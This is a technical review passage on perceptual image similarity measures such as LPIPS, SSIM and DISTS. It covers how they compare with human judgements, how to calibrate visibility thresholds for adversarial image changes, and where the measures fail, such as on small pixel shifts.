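|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 58.2 | 63.5 | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 57.2 | 64.3 |
| VGG-16, equal weights | 70.1 | 81.3 | 69.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
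| AlexNet, equal weights | 70.6 | 83.1 | 71.7 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet, learned weights | 73.9 | 83.4 | 71.5 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 69.8 |
| People | 80.8 | 84.4 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 73.9 |

On average, people score 10.7 points above L2. AlexNet with equal weights scores 5.7 points above L2, closing 53 per cent of the gap, and learned weights raise this to 6.6 points, or 62 per cent. The higher figure somewhat overstates how well LPIPS does, because the weights were learned from judgements about ordinary edits and network artefacts, which make up two of the six test sets. On the other four, which contain real program outputs, LPIPS closes 54 per cent of the gap with learned weights and 51 per cent with equal weights.

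The advantage is largest for ordinary edits, where AlexNet leads L2 by more than ten points, and for frame interpolation, where it leads by nearly eight. Both involve parts of the picture moving, which makes comparing pixels at fixed positions unreliable. Colourisation changes only colours, and AlexNet leads L2 by just 1.5 points, while VGG-16 trails L2 by 3.3. In deblurring, no measure in the table comes within five points of the human score.

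TID2013, an older collection of test images, supports the same reading. AlexNet did about as well there as FSIMc, the best hand-designed formula, but did not beat it. On the ordinary edits in BAPPS, FSIMc scored 61.4 per cent and AlexNet scored 70.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometric changes in BAPPS. LPIPS is therefore likely to help less than the average suggests when judging a change that moves nothing, such as faint noise.

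### The choice of network

An untrained network, with random weights, scores only 1.1 points above L2 in the forced-choice test, so most of the benefit comes from what the network learns. That learning does not require classification or human labels. Networks trained to reassemble shuffled pieces of a photograph scored 68.1 per cent, and networks trained to generate images and recover the hidden code behind each one scored 68.4, close to AlexNet's 68.9. Even kernels set by k-means, a simple method that groups similar patches, reached 66.6.

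Zhang and colleagues also compared networks with AlexNet's general design that were trained on different tasks. Networks whose features worked better for classifying objects tended to match people's judgements better, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.36 when the features were used to locate objects in a picture.

In comparisons between designs, stronger classifiers did not consistently make better measuring networks. VGG-16 classifies photographs more accurately than AlexNet and is six times its size, yet it scores 1.9 points lower with equal weights. SqueezeNet, less than a third of AlexNet's size, scores within 0.3 points of it. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared measuring networks on adversarial changes, AlexNet matched viewers' answers most closely, slightly ahead of an ordinary ResNet-50, which is a more accurate classifier. Even an untrained network did better than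 L2 in that comparison.

Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) suggest in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* that a distance built on a classifier's activations may miss some visible differences, because the classifier learns to ignore differences that do not affect the label, such as changes in an object's exact position or texture. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that better classification does not guarantee better distances.

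### Learned weights and full retraining

The channel weights come from the training half of the forced-choice data. For each comparison, the code computes the distances d₀ and d₁ from the original to the two versions. A small extra network G turns the pair of distances into a predicted probability that a person would pick the second version. Training reduces the loss

−h log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) log(1 − G(d₀, d₁))

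where h is 1 if people picked the second version and 0 if they picked the first. If the two judges disagreed, h is 0.5. The loss is small when the prediction matches the answer and grows steeply when a confident prediction is wrong. After every step, the code resets any negative weight to zero, because a negative weight would let a larger difference in some channel make two images count as more alike. The small network G plays no part in the finished LPIPS distance.

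Many weights end up at exactly zero. In AlexNet, 79.7 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 27.7 per cent in the fifth are zero, which leaves about 13 of the 64 first-layer channels with nonzero weights. A channel with weight zero can still affect the distance indirectly, because the code includes it in the length it divides the activations by. Suppose the activations at a position go from (3, 4) to (3, 0), and the first channel has weight 1 and the second has weight zero. The first channel is unchanged before normalisation but goes from 0.6 to 1 after it, so the position contributes 0.16 to the distance. With both weights at 1, it would contribute 0.80.

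The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained in full did very well on new patches with the kinds of alteration used in training. A retrained VGG-16 scored 81.4 per cent, compared with 82.6 for people and 79.4 for the same network with learned weights alone. The advantage disappeared on the outputs of real programs, which the training had not covered.

| Average over real program outputs | Equal weights | Learned weights | Retrained classifier | Trained from random values |
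|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 64.0 | 65.1 | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet | 65.0 | 65.3 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| VGG-16 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 64.6 |

For all three networks, retraining the whole classifier worked less well than learning the channel weights, and for AlexNet it worked less well than leaving the classifier unchanged. Full retraining adjusts thousands of times more numbers, so the network could fit the particular distortions in the training data. The channel weights can only scale existing features, and they improved results for 11 of the 12 combinations of network and program type. The gains are small, so Laidlaw and colleagues could reasonably omit the learned weights.

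### SSIM, DISTS, DreamSim and newer measures

SSIM, short for structural similarity index, dates from 2004 and needs no network. It compares small windows of the two images using the average brightness μ, the spread σ and the covariance c, which is positive when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a window is

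[2μμ′/(μ² + μ′²)] × [2σσ′/(σ² + σ′²)] × [c/(σσ′)]

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1. The shifted stripes score close to −1, the lowest possible value, because one window is light exactly where the other is dark. SSIM was clearly better than L2 at judging noise and compression, but it still compares the two images position by position.

Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can be low for images that look alike and high for images of different subjects. A photograph of a horse and its slightly shifted and rotated copy scored only 0.36. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face. Adding noise to the original animal picture and the original portrait gave lower scores of 0.77 and 0.87, even though the subjects stayed the same.

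Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), from 2020, applies similar ratios to the activations of a network. As *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (2026) sets out, it computes two numbers from the corresponding feature maps, again with small constants left out here:

S = 2μμ′/(μ² + μ′²) and T = 2c/(σ² + σ′²)

The DISTS distance is one minus a weighted sum of the S and T values, so identical images get zero. S depends only on a channel's average response over the whole map. Two photographs of the same lawn can therefore have a high S even though no blade of grass is in the same place, while LPIPS compares the lawns position by position. But T depends on position, so the weights determine how much rearrangement increases the DISTS distance.

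DreamSim, from 2023, is designed for larger differences, such as pose, viewpoint and style, and was trained on human judgements of generated images. It has an advantage where texture matters as a whole. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from the same real texture with 10,000 pairs of a real crop and a generated imitation. A good measure should rate the pairs of real crops as closer, and DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS. The test included no human judgements, so whether people would also see the real crops as closer was an assumption.

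*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, published in July 2026, compares LPIPS with much larger models, including Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4, which are general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI that accept images as well as text. The paper used forced choices between outputs of programs that edit pictures, combine them, show a scene from a new viewpoint or turn a picture into a three-dimensional model.

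| Agreement with people (%) | Editing | Combining | New viewpoint | Picture to 3D | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 62.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 | 65.9 | 69.5 |
| DreamSim | 63.7 | 67.0 | 96.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.6 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 74.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4 | 78.6 | 96.6 | 78.5 | 77.9 |

LPIPS has the lowest overall score of these four, 8.4 points behind GPT-5.4, but it still performs well for a model of its size. It matches the others on new viewpoints and slightly outscores DreamSim on combined pictures. InternVL3.5, an open general-purpose model with eight billion parameters, scored 69.6, almost the same as LPIPS. LPIPS falls behind mostly on tasks where the outputs differ in content, so a viewer has to decide which difference matters more.

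The ranking may not hold for imperceptible changes. The outputs in such a test differ visibly from the original, and a method that is good at choosing between two visible differences may not be good at detecting a faint one. A hosted general-purpose model is also hard to use in a search for adversarial examples, because the search repeatedly needs the gradient of the distance with respect to every pixel.

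*CLPIPS* (2026) objects that LPIPS uses a single scale for everyone, although one user may care about colour and another about composition, and proposes a personalised version. Personalisation matters for design tools but less for imperceptibility, because users can't weigh a change differently if none of them notices it.

Seidler and colleagues go back to pixels instead. Their measure, SUSS, trains a network to predict, for each image, which small alterations people would tolerate, such as slight shifts, rotations and changes of colour. The network outputs a table of numbers L that depends on the image. The software multiplies the pixel difference R by this table and adds up the squares, so each part of the score has the form

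½ Σ (LᵀR)²

If L were the identity, this distance would be half the squared L2 norm. The learned L shrinks the patterns of difference that viewers tolerate and enlarges the others. For a given original, LᵀR is a linear function of the pixel difference, so a user can display it as a picture and see which differences affected the distance. The activations behind LPIPS can't be interpreted this directly.

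The 2018 dataset, BAPPS, remains a common test for this work. *ChatVis* (2025) describes it as a widespread reference and names a later measure, LASI, that uses no deep features. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026), which compares geometry and colour, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which studies how well different models match human vision, both use BAPPS. This reuse makes results comparable, but it also ties the field to small patches and to the distortions that one team chose.

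### Five kinds of adversarial change

Forced choices between blurred and warped patches are some way from adversarial examples. Laidlaw and colleagues made the comparison on adversarial images directly, with photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used five kinds of attack:

- changes within an L-infinity limit;
- changes within an L2 limit;
- changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores;
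- small movements of pixels, which bend the picture slightly (StAdv);
- recolouring, which replaces each colour with a nearby one throughout the picture (ReColorAdv).

They then measured the distance between each altered image and its original. The L2 and L-infinity distances differed enormously between the five kinds of altered image, but the LPIPS distances fell in much the same range for all of them.

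A moved edge shows why the pixel norms vary so widely. If a boundary between grey levels 50 and 200 moves by one pixel, the values along it change by 150, so an L-infinity limit must be at least 150 to allow the movement. But every colour value is within 128 levels of 128, so the same limit would also allow any photograph to be replaced with a blank grey rectangle. A limit of 8 excludes both changes, and no limit allows the moved edge while excluding the rectangle. In contrast, a single LPIPS limit can allow changes of all five kinds without becoming far too loose.

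The five kinds of attack were only roughly alike in visibility. At the limits that Laidlaw and colleagues label medium, viewers judged 11 to 17 per cent of image pairs to be different for four of the attacks, but 42 per cent for recolouring. LPIPS puts different kinds of change on a common scale far better than pixel norms do, but changes with the same LPIPS distance can still differ in visibility.

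### Spreading a fixed amount of change

The L1 norm is the sum of all absolute changes, so a few large changes can have the same L1 norm as many small ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat studied this by giving three existing attacks a fixed L1 budget and capping how much any one colour value could change.

On ImageNet, the budget allowed a total change of 20 across all colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack could use the whole budget by moving 20 values from one end of the scale to the other. With a cap of 4/255 on the change to each value, it would have to change at least 20 × 255/4 = 1,275 values to use the same budget. The program enforces the cap at every step of the search, so that the attack can change other values instead. In one test on small photographs, an attack succeeded 92 per cent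 of the time when the program enforced the cap during the search, but only 4 per cent when it trimmed the finished changes to the same cap.

Capping the APGD attack on a ResNet-50 at 4/255 lowered its success rate only from 89.4 to 85.5 per cent. The cap reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68 per cent, from 0.0155 to 0.0049, and the median DISTS distance from 0.0194 to 0.0074. For the other two attacks, a cap of 8/255 reduced LPIPS by a smaller amount, 26 and 38 per cent. The distances still fell when Shirian and colleagues compared only photographs on which both the capped and the uncapped attack had succeeded.

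Part of the drop could come from capped attacks using less of their budget, because the LPIPS comparison did not hold the L1 norm equal. A separate comparison at equal L1 norm confirms that the shape of the change differs. The median largest change was 0.457 (about 117 levels) without the cap and 0.016 (4 levels) with it. With the cap, the effective number of altered values, which equals n when n values change by the same amount, rose from about 215 to 1,770.

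LPIPS is thus sensitive to something that an L1 budget does not measure. This does not show that viewers would notice the difference, and Shirian and colleagues say that their measurements do not establish imperceptibility. Both medians are far below the cut-offs of 0.2 to 0.5 that other papers have borrowed. Under any of those cut-offs, the concentrated changes would pass as easily as the faint ones, and only the pixel cap would separate them.

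### The case for pixel norms

Pixel norms remain the usual choice in work on adversarial examples, partly out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those because other papers had. But there are also good reasons to keep using them.

Pixel-space norms take very little computation. An L2 norm on an image 224 pixels square takes 150,528 multiplications. AlexNet's first layer alone applies 64 kernels of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights at 3,025 positions, which takes about 70 million multiplications per image, nearly 470 times as many. A search for adversarial examples repeats the distance calculation at every step.

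Pixel norms are also exact and reproducible. Two people with the same pair of files will get the same norm if they use the same colour scale. To get the same LPIPS distance, they would also have to agree on the network, the layers, the version of the weights and where to add the small constant in the normalisation. A pixel norm is also zero only when the images are identical, whereas LPIPS can be zero for images that differ.

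Pixel-space norms don't depend on any network, which matters most when a network is under test. If the classifier under test also serves as the measuring network, its blind spots affect both the label and the distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* showed that even a separate measuring network can be attacked. An attacker can exploit the poor match between L2 and human vision, but cannot lower the L2 norm of a given change.

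The simple shape of a norm limit makes it easier to search for changes within the limit and to prove results about all of them. A program can bring a change back within an L-infinity limit of 8 in one step, by cutting every larger value down to 8. Laidlaw and colleagues have to approach an LPIPS limit by repeated trial, and one of their methods runs the network eleven times to do this. Proofs that cover every change in a set usually start from a norm limit because its boundary has a known formula.

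A very small pixel norm can be better evidence of imperceptibility than LPIPS. If no colour value changes by more than one level out of 255, a viewer will see practically no difference, whatever the picture shows. No LPIPS value gives the same assurance, because visible changes can have a distance of zero. However, such a strict pixel limit also excludes nearly every shift, warp and recolouring that people wouldn't notice.

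Sharif and colleagues describe this trade-off in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. A limit is necessary if it includes every change that leaves the image looking the same to people, and sufficient if it includes only such changes. Pixel norms are neither at the limits in common use, and the other measures they considered also had failures of both kinds.

Combining the two measures helps only partly. Requiring both a low LPIPS distance and a small L-infinity norm would reject the bright dots of an uncapped L1 attack, but it would also reject a photograph shifted by one pixel. Accepting a change that passes either test would admit the shift, but also every visible change that one of the two measures misses. Sharif and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test altered images on people as well as compute distances.

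## Setting a threshold from human tests

LPIPS gives almost any change a distance above zero, and it has no built-in value below which a change is invisible. That threshold has to come from tests with viewers. Zhang and colleagues used a same-or-different test to check how well distances rank pairs of images, and Laidlaw and colleagues used one to find out how often people notice adversarial changes. Neither test produced a threshold that holds for every kind of change.

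### Calibrating a cut-off

A cut-off is valid only for changes similar to those shown to viewers, so the test has to include every kind of change it will be used to judge. For each kind, the experimenter makes copies of the photographs with the change at several strengths, from invisible to obvious, and computes each copy's distance from its original. The photographs should include smooth areas and busy textures, because the same noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel.

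Viewers then see the pairs in random order and answer "same" or "different". Some pairs must be identical, because people sometimes call identical images different through inattention or guessing. The share of identical pairs that they call different is the baseline for the other results.

The next step is to fit a curve to the share of "different" answers at each distance. One suitable curve is

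P(d) = b + (1 − b) / (1 + (m/d)^s)

where b is the baseline, m is the distance at which the curve is halfway between the baseline and 100 per cent, and s sets how steeply it rises. Suppose a fit gives b = 0.04, m = 0.5 and s = 3. If the experimenter accepts changes that people call different 10 per cent of the time, the cut-off is 0.20. Accepting 20 per cent raises it to 0.29, and accepting 50 per cent raises it to 0.49. The data can't decide which rate is acceptable, so anyone who publishes a cut-off should state the rate too.

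Collecting more judgements also makes the estimate more precise. A share of 10 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 independent judgements and about 1 point with 1,000. Judgements of the same pair by different people are not fully independent, so adding photographs helps more than adding viewers.

An average detection rate of 10 per cent may also mean either that people notice each change one time in ten, or that the change is obvious in one photograph in ten and invisible in the rest. The experimenter has to check the results for each photograph to find out which, and should then test the cut-off on photographs that weren't used to fit it.

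### Ranking pairs by how easily people confuse them

In a forced-choice test, participants can decide which aspect of similarity to attend to, so Zhang and colleagues added a same-or-different test, in which each question has a correct answer. Online workers saw an original patch and an altered one for one second each, with a 250-millisecond gap. The test covered 9,600 patches with three judgements each.

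Each participant judged 160 altered pairs and 40 checks, of which 32 were identical pairs and 8 had heavy noise. Before starting, they practised on ten pairs, four of them identical, so that they would expect about 40 per cent of the pairs to be the same. The real share was 32 in 200, or 16 per cent. That expectation may have led them to answer "same" more often.

They answered "same" for 27.9 per cent of the altered pairs, so most of the changes were visible. They also answered "same" for 70.4 per cent of the checks, or about 28 in 40. If they spotted the noise every time, they called about 28 of the 32 identical pairs the same, which puts the baseline at 12 per cent. If they sometimes missed the noise, the baseline was higher.

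Zhang and colleagues scored each measure by its average precision. They ranked the pairs from the smallest distance to the largest, and a good measure puts the pairs that people called "same" first. Suppose the ranked answers for four pairs are same, different, same, different. At the first "same", one pair out of one is correct. At the second, two out of three are. The average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, and a perfect order would score 1.

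Measures that did well on this test also did well on the forced-choice test, with a correlation of 0.928 across methods. This is good evidence that scoring well on both tests depends on the same qualities in a measure. But average precision depends only on the order of the pairs. Multiplying every distance by ten would leave the score unchanged, so a high score doesn't show where to put a cut-off.

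### How often people noticed adversarial changes

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same timing with whole photographs and adversarial changes. They tested the five kinds of attack from the pixel-norm comparison and two of their own, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA). These two search for adversarial examples within a limit on the LPIPS distance. They tested each of the seven attacks at three limits, for 21 combinations.

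Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. An even split would give each combination about 133 pairs and 670 answers, but the paper reports about 1,000 answers per combination. Participants called only 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different. The table shows the share of altered pairs that they called different, with the limit in brackets.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
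|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 7% (2) | 11% (4) | 39% (8) |
| L2, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 8% (600) | 12% (1,200) | 51% (2,400) |
| Numbers stored by JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) |
| Small movements (StAdv) | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
| PPGD, root-form LPIPS | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
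| LPA, root-form LPIPS | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

At the common L-infinity limit of 8/255, people answered "different" for 39 per cent of pairs. Halving the limit to 4/255 cut the share to 11 per cent. Some of these answers were probably guesses. If people who miss a change still answer "different" at the baseline rate b, a share p of "different" answers means that people noticed the change at a rate of (p − b)/(1 − b). This correction lowers 39 per cent to 36 and 11 per cent to 7.

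PPGD and LPA are the most direct tests of what a limit on LPIPS achieves. At a root-form limit of 0.5, people noticed 9 per cent of PPGD's changes and 27 per cent of LPA's. At 1.0, they noticed 25 and 45 per cent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap at 0.5, because the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points even if the five answers on each pair count as only one. Part of the gap may arise because a limit only caps the distance, and PPGD may stop further below the cap than LPA does.

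Whatever the cause, a limit of 0.5 does not correspond to a single rate at which people notice changes. Even at 0.25, the smallest limit tested, people called 14 per cent of the LPA pairs different, more than three times the baseline. Keeping that rate to at most 10 per cent for both attacks would require a limit below 0.25.

Each attack in the study targeted a classifier that the team had trained to resist it. Changes that fool an ordinary classifier can have a different pattern, so people might notice them more or less often at the same limit.

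### What the correlation of 0.94 supports

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared LPIPS with the participants' answers. For each attack and limit, they calculated the average LPIPS distance between the altered images and their originals, and the share of pairs that people called different. The two had a correlation of 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Average LPIPS distance therefore predicts well which attack settings people will notice more often.

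A correlation between averages can be much higher than the correlation between individual images. In this invented example, each of three attack settings has three images:

| Setting | Distances | Share who noticed | Average distance | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.2 | 10% |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 40%, 30%, 20% | 0.4 | 30% |
| C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.6 | 50% |

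The averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation between distance and the share of people who notice the change is 1. Across the nine individual images it is only 0.6, and within each setting people notice changes with larger distances less often. Two of the images have a distance of 0.3, so a cut-off of 0.3 would accept both, even though nobody notices the change in one and 40 per cent notice it in the other.

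Real images may not behave like this, but a correlation of averages can't rule it out. The team released its images and the participants' answers, so other researchers can check how well LPIPS predicts the result for a single photograph, though with five answers per pair the estimate would be noisy.

Laidlaw and colleagues allow the threshold to vary between images, so a single threshold may not suit them all. Their participants saw each image only once, for one second, on their own screens, so the shares in the table do not measure what people would notice on careful inspection.

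### Why 0.5 cannot be compared with published scores

Most published LPIPS values are squared distances with learned weights, while the limits in this study are unsquared distances without weights. A limit of 0.5 becomes 0.25 when squared, but no formula can correct for the weights, because they apply to each channel separately and the total does not show which channels changed.

For example, two altered images might both have an unweighted squared distance of 0.25. If the first image's change falls entirely in channels with a stored weight of 0.1, its weighted distance is 0.025. If the second image's change falls entirely in channels with a stored weight of 0.6, its weighted distance is 0.15. The second image's published score is six times the first's, although both images are at the same limit in the study.

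The only reliable way to convert the result is to recompute the distances by running the weighted version on the released pairs, then fit a new curve to the participants' answers. Until that is done, a published score of 0.2 can't count as safely below Laidlaw's 0.5.

### A threshold from the laboratory

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) worked out an invisibility threshold for six measures, including the weighted VGG version of LPIPS, in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*. They started from TID2013, whose altered images people had already rated for visible damage, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Five observers then saw altered images next to their originals and had to pick the altered one. The test used 20 levels of damage with 15 repeats each, for a total of 1,500 choices across the five observers.

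Forced choice removes the problem of people who answer "same" whenever they are unsure. An observer who sees no difference is right half the time, and one who sees it clearly is always right. The team fitted the curve

p = 1/2 + 1 / (2(1 + e^(−k(D − D₀))))

where D is the damage rating and k is the steepness. At the threshold D₀, observers are right 75 per cent of the time. The fit gave D₀ = 0.44, with an uncertainty of 0.05.

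To express this threshold as an LPIPS value, the team fitted D = a × d^b to the ratings and distances of the TID2013 images, with d as the distance and a and b as constants, and solved for d:

d₀ = (0.44/a)^(1/b)

The conversion can magnify the uncertainty. If b were 0.5, an 11 per cent error in D₀ would become an error of more than 20 per cent in d₀.

The team then tested whether the threshold also applies to other kinds of change. They measured how far natural photographs could be shifted, rotated or enlarged before people noticed, and compared this with the point at which LPIPS reached its threshold.

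| Change | People | LPIPS on ImageNet photographs | LPIPS on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, in degrees of visual angle | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rotation, in degrees | 3.6 | 0.15 | 3.7 |
| Enlargement | 3% | 0.9% | 20% |

On ImageNet photographs, LPIPS crosses the threshold at a rotation 24 times smaller than the one people notice. On handwritten digits, its limit for rotation is close to the human one, but its limit for enlargement is far too high. None of the six measures matched human judgements on every type of change, so a cut-off set from one collection of altered images can be far too strict for some changes and too loose for others.

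Human thresholds also vary between experiments. The threshold Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found for shifts is about ten times the 0.024 degrees they cite from an older experiment on simple artificial patterns.

### Contrast, texture and colour

Vision scientists have used simple patterns to measure the limits of sight for decades, and two recent studies apply such measurements to networks. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests 34 image and video quality measures. In the detection test, a measure compares a plain grey image with a copy that contains a faint patch of stripes. In the masking tests, both images also contain a stronger pattern of stripes or random noise, which makes the faint patch harder for people to see.

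The score is the correlation between a measure's output and the patch's contrast, where contrast is given as a multiple of the lowest contrast people can detect. A score of 1 means the output follows human thresholds closely. PSNR, in the first row of the table, expresses the average squared pixel difference on a logarithmic scale.

| Measure | Plain background | Masked by stripes | Masked by noise |
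|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, brightness only | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.469 |
| SSIM | 0.062 | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 0.393 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.903 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.695 | 0.861 | 0.897 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.890 | 0.701 | 0.570 |

LPIPS does very well when a texture hides the change, although it wasn't trained on masking data. With VGG, it scores highest of 34 measures on masking by noise. On a plain background, both versions of LPIPS do slightly worse than PSNR. People are most sensitive to stripes at two to four cycles per degree of visual angle, but LPIPS is most sensitive at other widths. A very faint background pattern can make a matching patch easier to see, and LPIPS shows this effect too, but at a higher contrast than people do.

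A single cut-off could therefore work fairly well for noise on grass or gravel but badly for noise on a clear sky. ColorVideoVDP scores high on plain backgrounds because it contains an explicit model of human contrast sensitivity, especially since the test took its human thresholds from the same model. HDR-VDP-3 does well on all three tests, but an earlier version of HDR-VDP scored below L2 in Zhang's forced-choice test, so a measure that matches detection thresholds well may still rank visible changes poorly.

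LPIPS also has no input for screen size or viewing distance. Hammou and colleagues had to assume about 60 pixels per degree of visual angle. At that resolution, stripes one pixel wide have 30 cycles per degree. At half the viewing distance, the same stripes have 15 cycles per degree, which is closer to the range where sight is sharpest, so they are easier to see, but the LPIPS value stays the same. A calibrated cut-off should therefore come with the viewing distance and screen resolution of the test.

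Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared 50 networks with standard data on the smallest colour differences that people can see (*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, 2026). They took 18 reference colours at several levels of saturation and sampled 500 colours near each, half of which people cannot tell from the reference. They then checked whether the 250 colours that a network placed closest to the reference were the same 250 that people cannot tell from it.

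The best network reached an overlap of about 0.22, where 1 is perfect. This figure is hard to interpret because choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would give about 0.33 on average. The ranking may be more informative. VGG-16 was competitive with much larger and newer networks, so a stronger measuring network may not fix errors with colour. The test used plain patches and one list of activations per network, so it does not measure LPIPS directly.

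### Existing measurements of visibility

Researchers may be able to calibrate LPIPS for compression using existing human tests. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) lists several collections in which people marked where compression becomes visible. MCL-JCI, from 2016, has 50 photographs, each at 100 strengths of JPEG compression. KonJND-1k, from 2022, has 1,008 originals and two compression formats. Computing LPIPS at each marked point would show how much the threshold varies between photographs, but would not provide thresholds for adversarial noise or recolouring.

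The phrase "just noticeable difference" sometimes refers to a network's threshold rather than a person's. The same 2025 paper also uses it for the smallest change that a model detects. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) uses it for the largest distortion of a network's activations that leaves its task performance intact. These thresholds describe a network's behaviour, so they cannot serve as a cut-off for human vision.

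### Harmless edits as a yardstick

Many researchers compare a change with an ordinary edit they consider harmless instead of testing it on viewers. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 to distort a model's confidence in its answers. They measured similarity with LPIPS, using AlexNet, and with SSIM, for which higher values mean more similar images.

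| Change | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95, almost lossless | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Adversarial change | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The adversarial change has a slightly smaller LPIPS distance than the crop and about eleven times the distance of the JPEG compression. The laboratory results suggest that equal distances don't mean equal visibility, because LPIPS is sensitive to shifts and enlargements of photographs that people miss. On an image 224 pixels wide, removing two pixels from each side and enlarging the rest changes the scale by 1.8 per cent, below the 3 per cent that people notice. The crop can therefore have a large distance and still be invisible, while noise with the same distance may be visible. JPEG compression is a much stricter standard than the crop, and a fairer one because it leaves objects in place, as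 adversarial noise does.

The highest LPIPS distance for an individual adversarial image was 0.385, nearly six times the average. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that the change is perceptible in a minority of images on close inspection, and they do not claim that it is invisible.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares its attack with compression, blur and noise, and notes that JPEG compression left significant artefacts despite having lower LPIPS values than the attack. An LPIPS value lower than that of heavy compression is therefore weak evidence that a change is hard to see.

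The same paper describes an attack with an LPIPS of about 0.24 as "reasonably imperceptible". *RAID* reports the same average at 16/255 but declines to call the changes imperceptible. At 8/255, its average is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so many individual images lie well above the average. Neither paper's LPIPS values can show whether viewers would notice the changes. Laidlaw's participants noticed 39 per cent of the L-infinity changes at 8/255. The attacks and photographs were different, but that result is a reason to test viewers before calling any change at this limit imperceptible.

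## Where the measurement gives the wrong answer

Even a carefully calibrated cut-off can fail on a particular image. It can raise a false alarm, when the distance is large but people do not see the change, or miss a visible change because the distance is small. Misses do more damage to a claim of imperceptibility, because a false alarm only makes someone reject a harmless change. Both kinds of error are moderate with ordinary edits such as a slight shift, but a program that searches for errors can easily produce both.

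### Shifts of a few pixels

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first measured how well people notice shifts. They cut a 256×256-pixel patch from each of 50 photographs, then a second patch offset from the first by up to nine pixels. Thirty participants saw each pair side by side and said whether the two patches were the same. The participants knew that some pairs would be shifted, which probably made them more alert.

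| Shift in pixels | Pairs called the same |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% |
| 3 | 34.7% |
| 5 | 26.7% |
| 9 | 10.0% |

Participants called 6.7 per cent of the identical pairs different. Corrected for such answers, the detection rate was about 14 per cent for a one-pixel shift and about 40 per cent for a two-pixel shift. A one-pixel shift is therefore close to imperceptible even under these conditions, unlike a two-pixel shift.

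In the next experiment, Ghildyal and Liu used the forced-choice items in BAPPS. They shifted both altered versions by one to three pixels relative to the original and counted how often this changed which version a metric rated as closer to it. The table gives the results for 256×256-pixel patches.

| Metric | Agreement with people | Reversed by 1 pixel | By 2 pixels | By 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
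| L2 | 62.92% | 3.59% | 7.55% | 10.82% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet, as published | 68.59% | 2.81% | 3.41% | 3.84% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet, retrained | 70.65% | 2.87% | 3.92% | 3.74% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 70.48% | 0.57% | 1.06% | 1.50% |

On 64 × 64 pixel patches, where one pixel is a larger part of the picture, a one-pixel shift reversed 6.79 per cent of the published LPIPS rankings and 12.27 per cent of the L2 rankings.

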